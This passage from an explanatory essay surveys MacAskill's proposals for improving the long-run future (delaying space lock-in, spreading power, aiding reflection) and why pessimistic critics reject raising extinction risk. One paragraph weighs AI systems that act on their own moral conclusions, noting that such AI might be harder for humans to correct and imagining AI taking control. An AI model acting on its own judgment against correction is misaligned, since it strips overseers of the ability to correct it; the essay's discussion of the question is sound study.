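The option value argument assumes that our successors will decide better than we would, but we could also try to make that true. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's table, raising the chance of good actors by one percentage point raises the value of survival by about 1.03. Removing one percentage point of risk from a pandemic that would leave no one to settle space adds at most 0.5, even if good actors are certain to be in charge. Removing one percentage point of AI takeover risk could add as much as 1.03, because it also keeps an indifferent actor from settling space. A percentage point of one kind may be much harder to gain than a point of another, but the comparison shows why critics of option value often recommend improving the future instead.

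MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* collects many proposals for doing so. He warns that he hasn't examined them closely and that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful.

Some proposals would delay lock-in. Countries could agree not to claim resources in space until most of them approve, or agree now on limits that would take effect only when the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. A new treaty could allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement, or only for science. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because hardly anyone expects such travel soon. The clause would also protect the option to stop by keeping settlement from starting too early.

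Other commitments could expire unless people renewed them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, so that the dead couldn't govern the living. The countries that founded Intelsat, an international satellite network, began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which took effect four years later. MacAskill says the interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He would use the same approach for questions we aren't yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have.

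Countries could also try to slow down AI development to give people more time to understand it, but each country might fear that the others would keep going. One solution is for a country or alliance with a large lead to slow down near the end. However, such a lead could give a small group enormous power, so MacAskill wants strong checks on whoever has it.

A second group of proposals would spread power more widely. To make coups harder, governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, and developers could build AI systems that obey the law and refuse to help anyone seize control. Several countries could develop advanced AI together. Countries that make essential parts for computer chips could use that position to demand a say. *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes another reason to preserve a variety of values, which is that a value system shared by the whole world would face much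 less pressure to change.

Spreading power makes a dictatorship less likely, but it would also make it harder to call off space settlement if most people came to regard it as terrible. The more groups that could settle space, the more likely it is that at least one of them will go ahead. Agreements made before settlement becomes possible could reduce this problem.

The remaining proposals would help people reflect before they make irreversible decisions. MacAskill suggests better voting methods and AI advisers that help people check facts, forecast consequences and examine their values. An independent agency could rate AI systems on whether they improve their users' judgement. He worries that governments will be too slow to adopt such tools when they need them most.

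MacAskill would also like AI systems to care about doing what is right while remaining unsure what that is. An AI with slightly wrong moral views would probably try to preserve them, but one with a slightly flawed way of thinking about morality might correct itself. This could help even if AI systems took control, because they might use their power for something valuable. He doubts that companies will build AI like this, since they want their products to be predictable and uncontroversial. The proposal also conflicts with safety, because an AI that acts on its own moral conclusions may be harder for humans to correct.

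We can act on these proposals without knowing what successors should eventually decide, but we have to judge which institutions and ways of thinking would help them decide well, and we could be wrong about that too.

### Why the critics don't want to raise the risk of extinction

The critics deny that someone who thinks survival has negative expected value is committed to making extinction more likely. Winston does so explicitly in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. DiGiovanni argues only that people who care about the long run may reasonably choose priorities other than preventing extinction.

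The far future is not the only thing that matters. Causing extinction would mean killing everyone alive, and most moral views that forbid killing would condemn that whatever its long-run effects. DiGiovanni thinks that moral uncertainty therefore counts strongly against causing extinction, as does common sense. Even someone confident that suffering matters most should take seriously that they might be wrong, especially because extinction is irreversible.

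He also gives reasons that apply to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Violence would badly discredit that cause and turn potential supporters against it. Almost everyone else wants humanity to survive, and people with different values can achieve more by cooperating than by trying to destroy what the others care about. An attempt to cause extinction could instead cause a lesser catastrophe. The survivors might be crueller and less able to cooperate, which could make the worst futures more likely.

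David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering, adds that only humans or their successors could end the cruelty of nature. In a passage that Brauner and Grosse-Holz reprint, he writes that he doesn't think it is "ethically fruitful to contemplate destroying human civilisation".

Pessimists also have a better alternative to extinction, which is to make good actors more likely to be in charge. In the original example, survival with the option is worth −1.25 when that chance is 50%, and extinction is worth 0. Raising the chance to 52% would make survival worth +0.8, and optimists would welcome the change as well.
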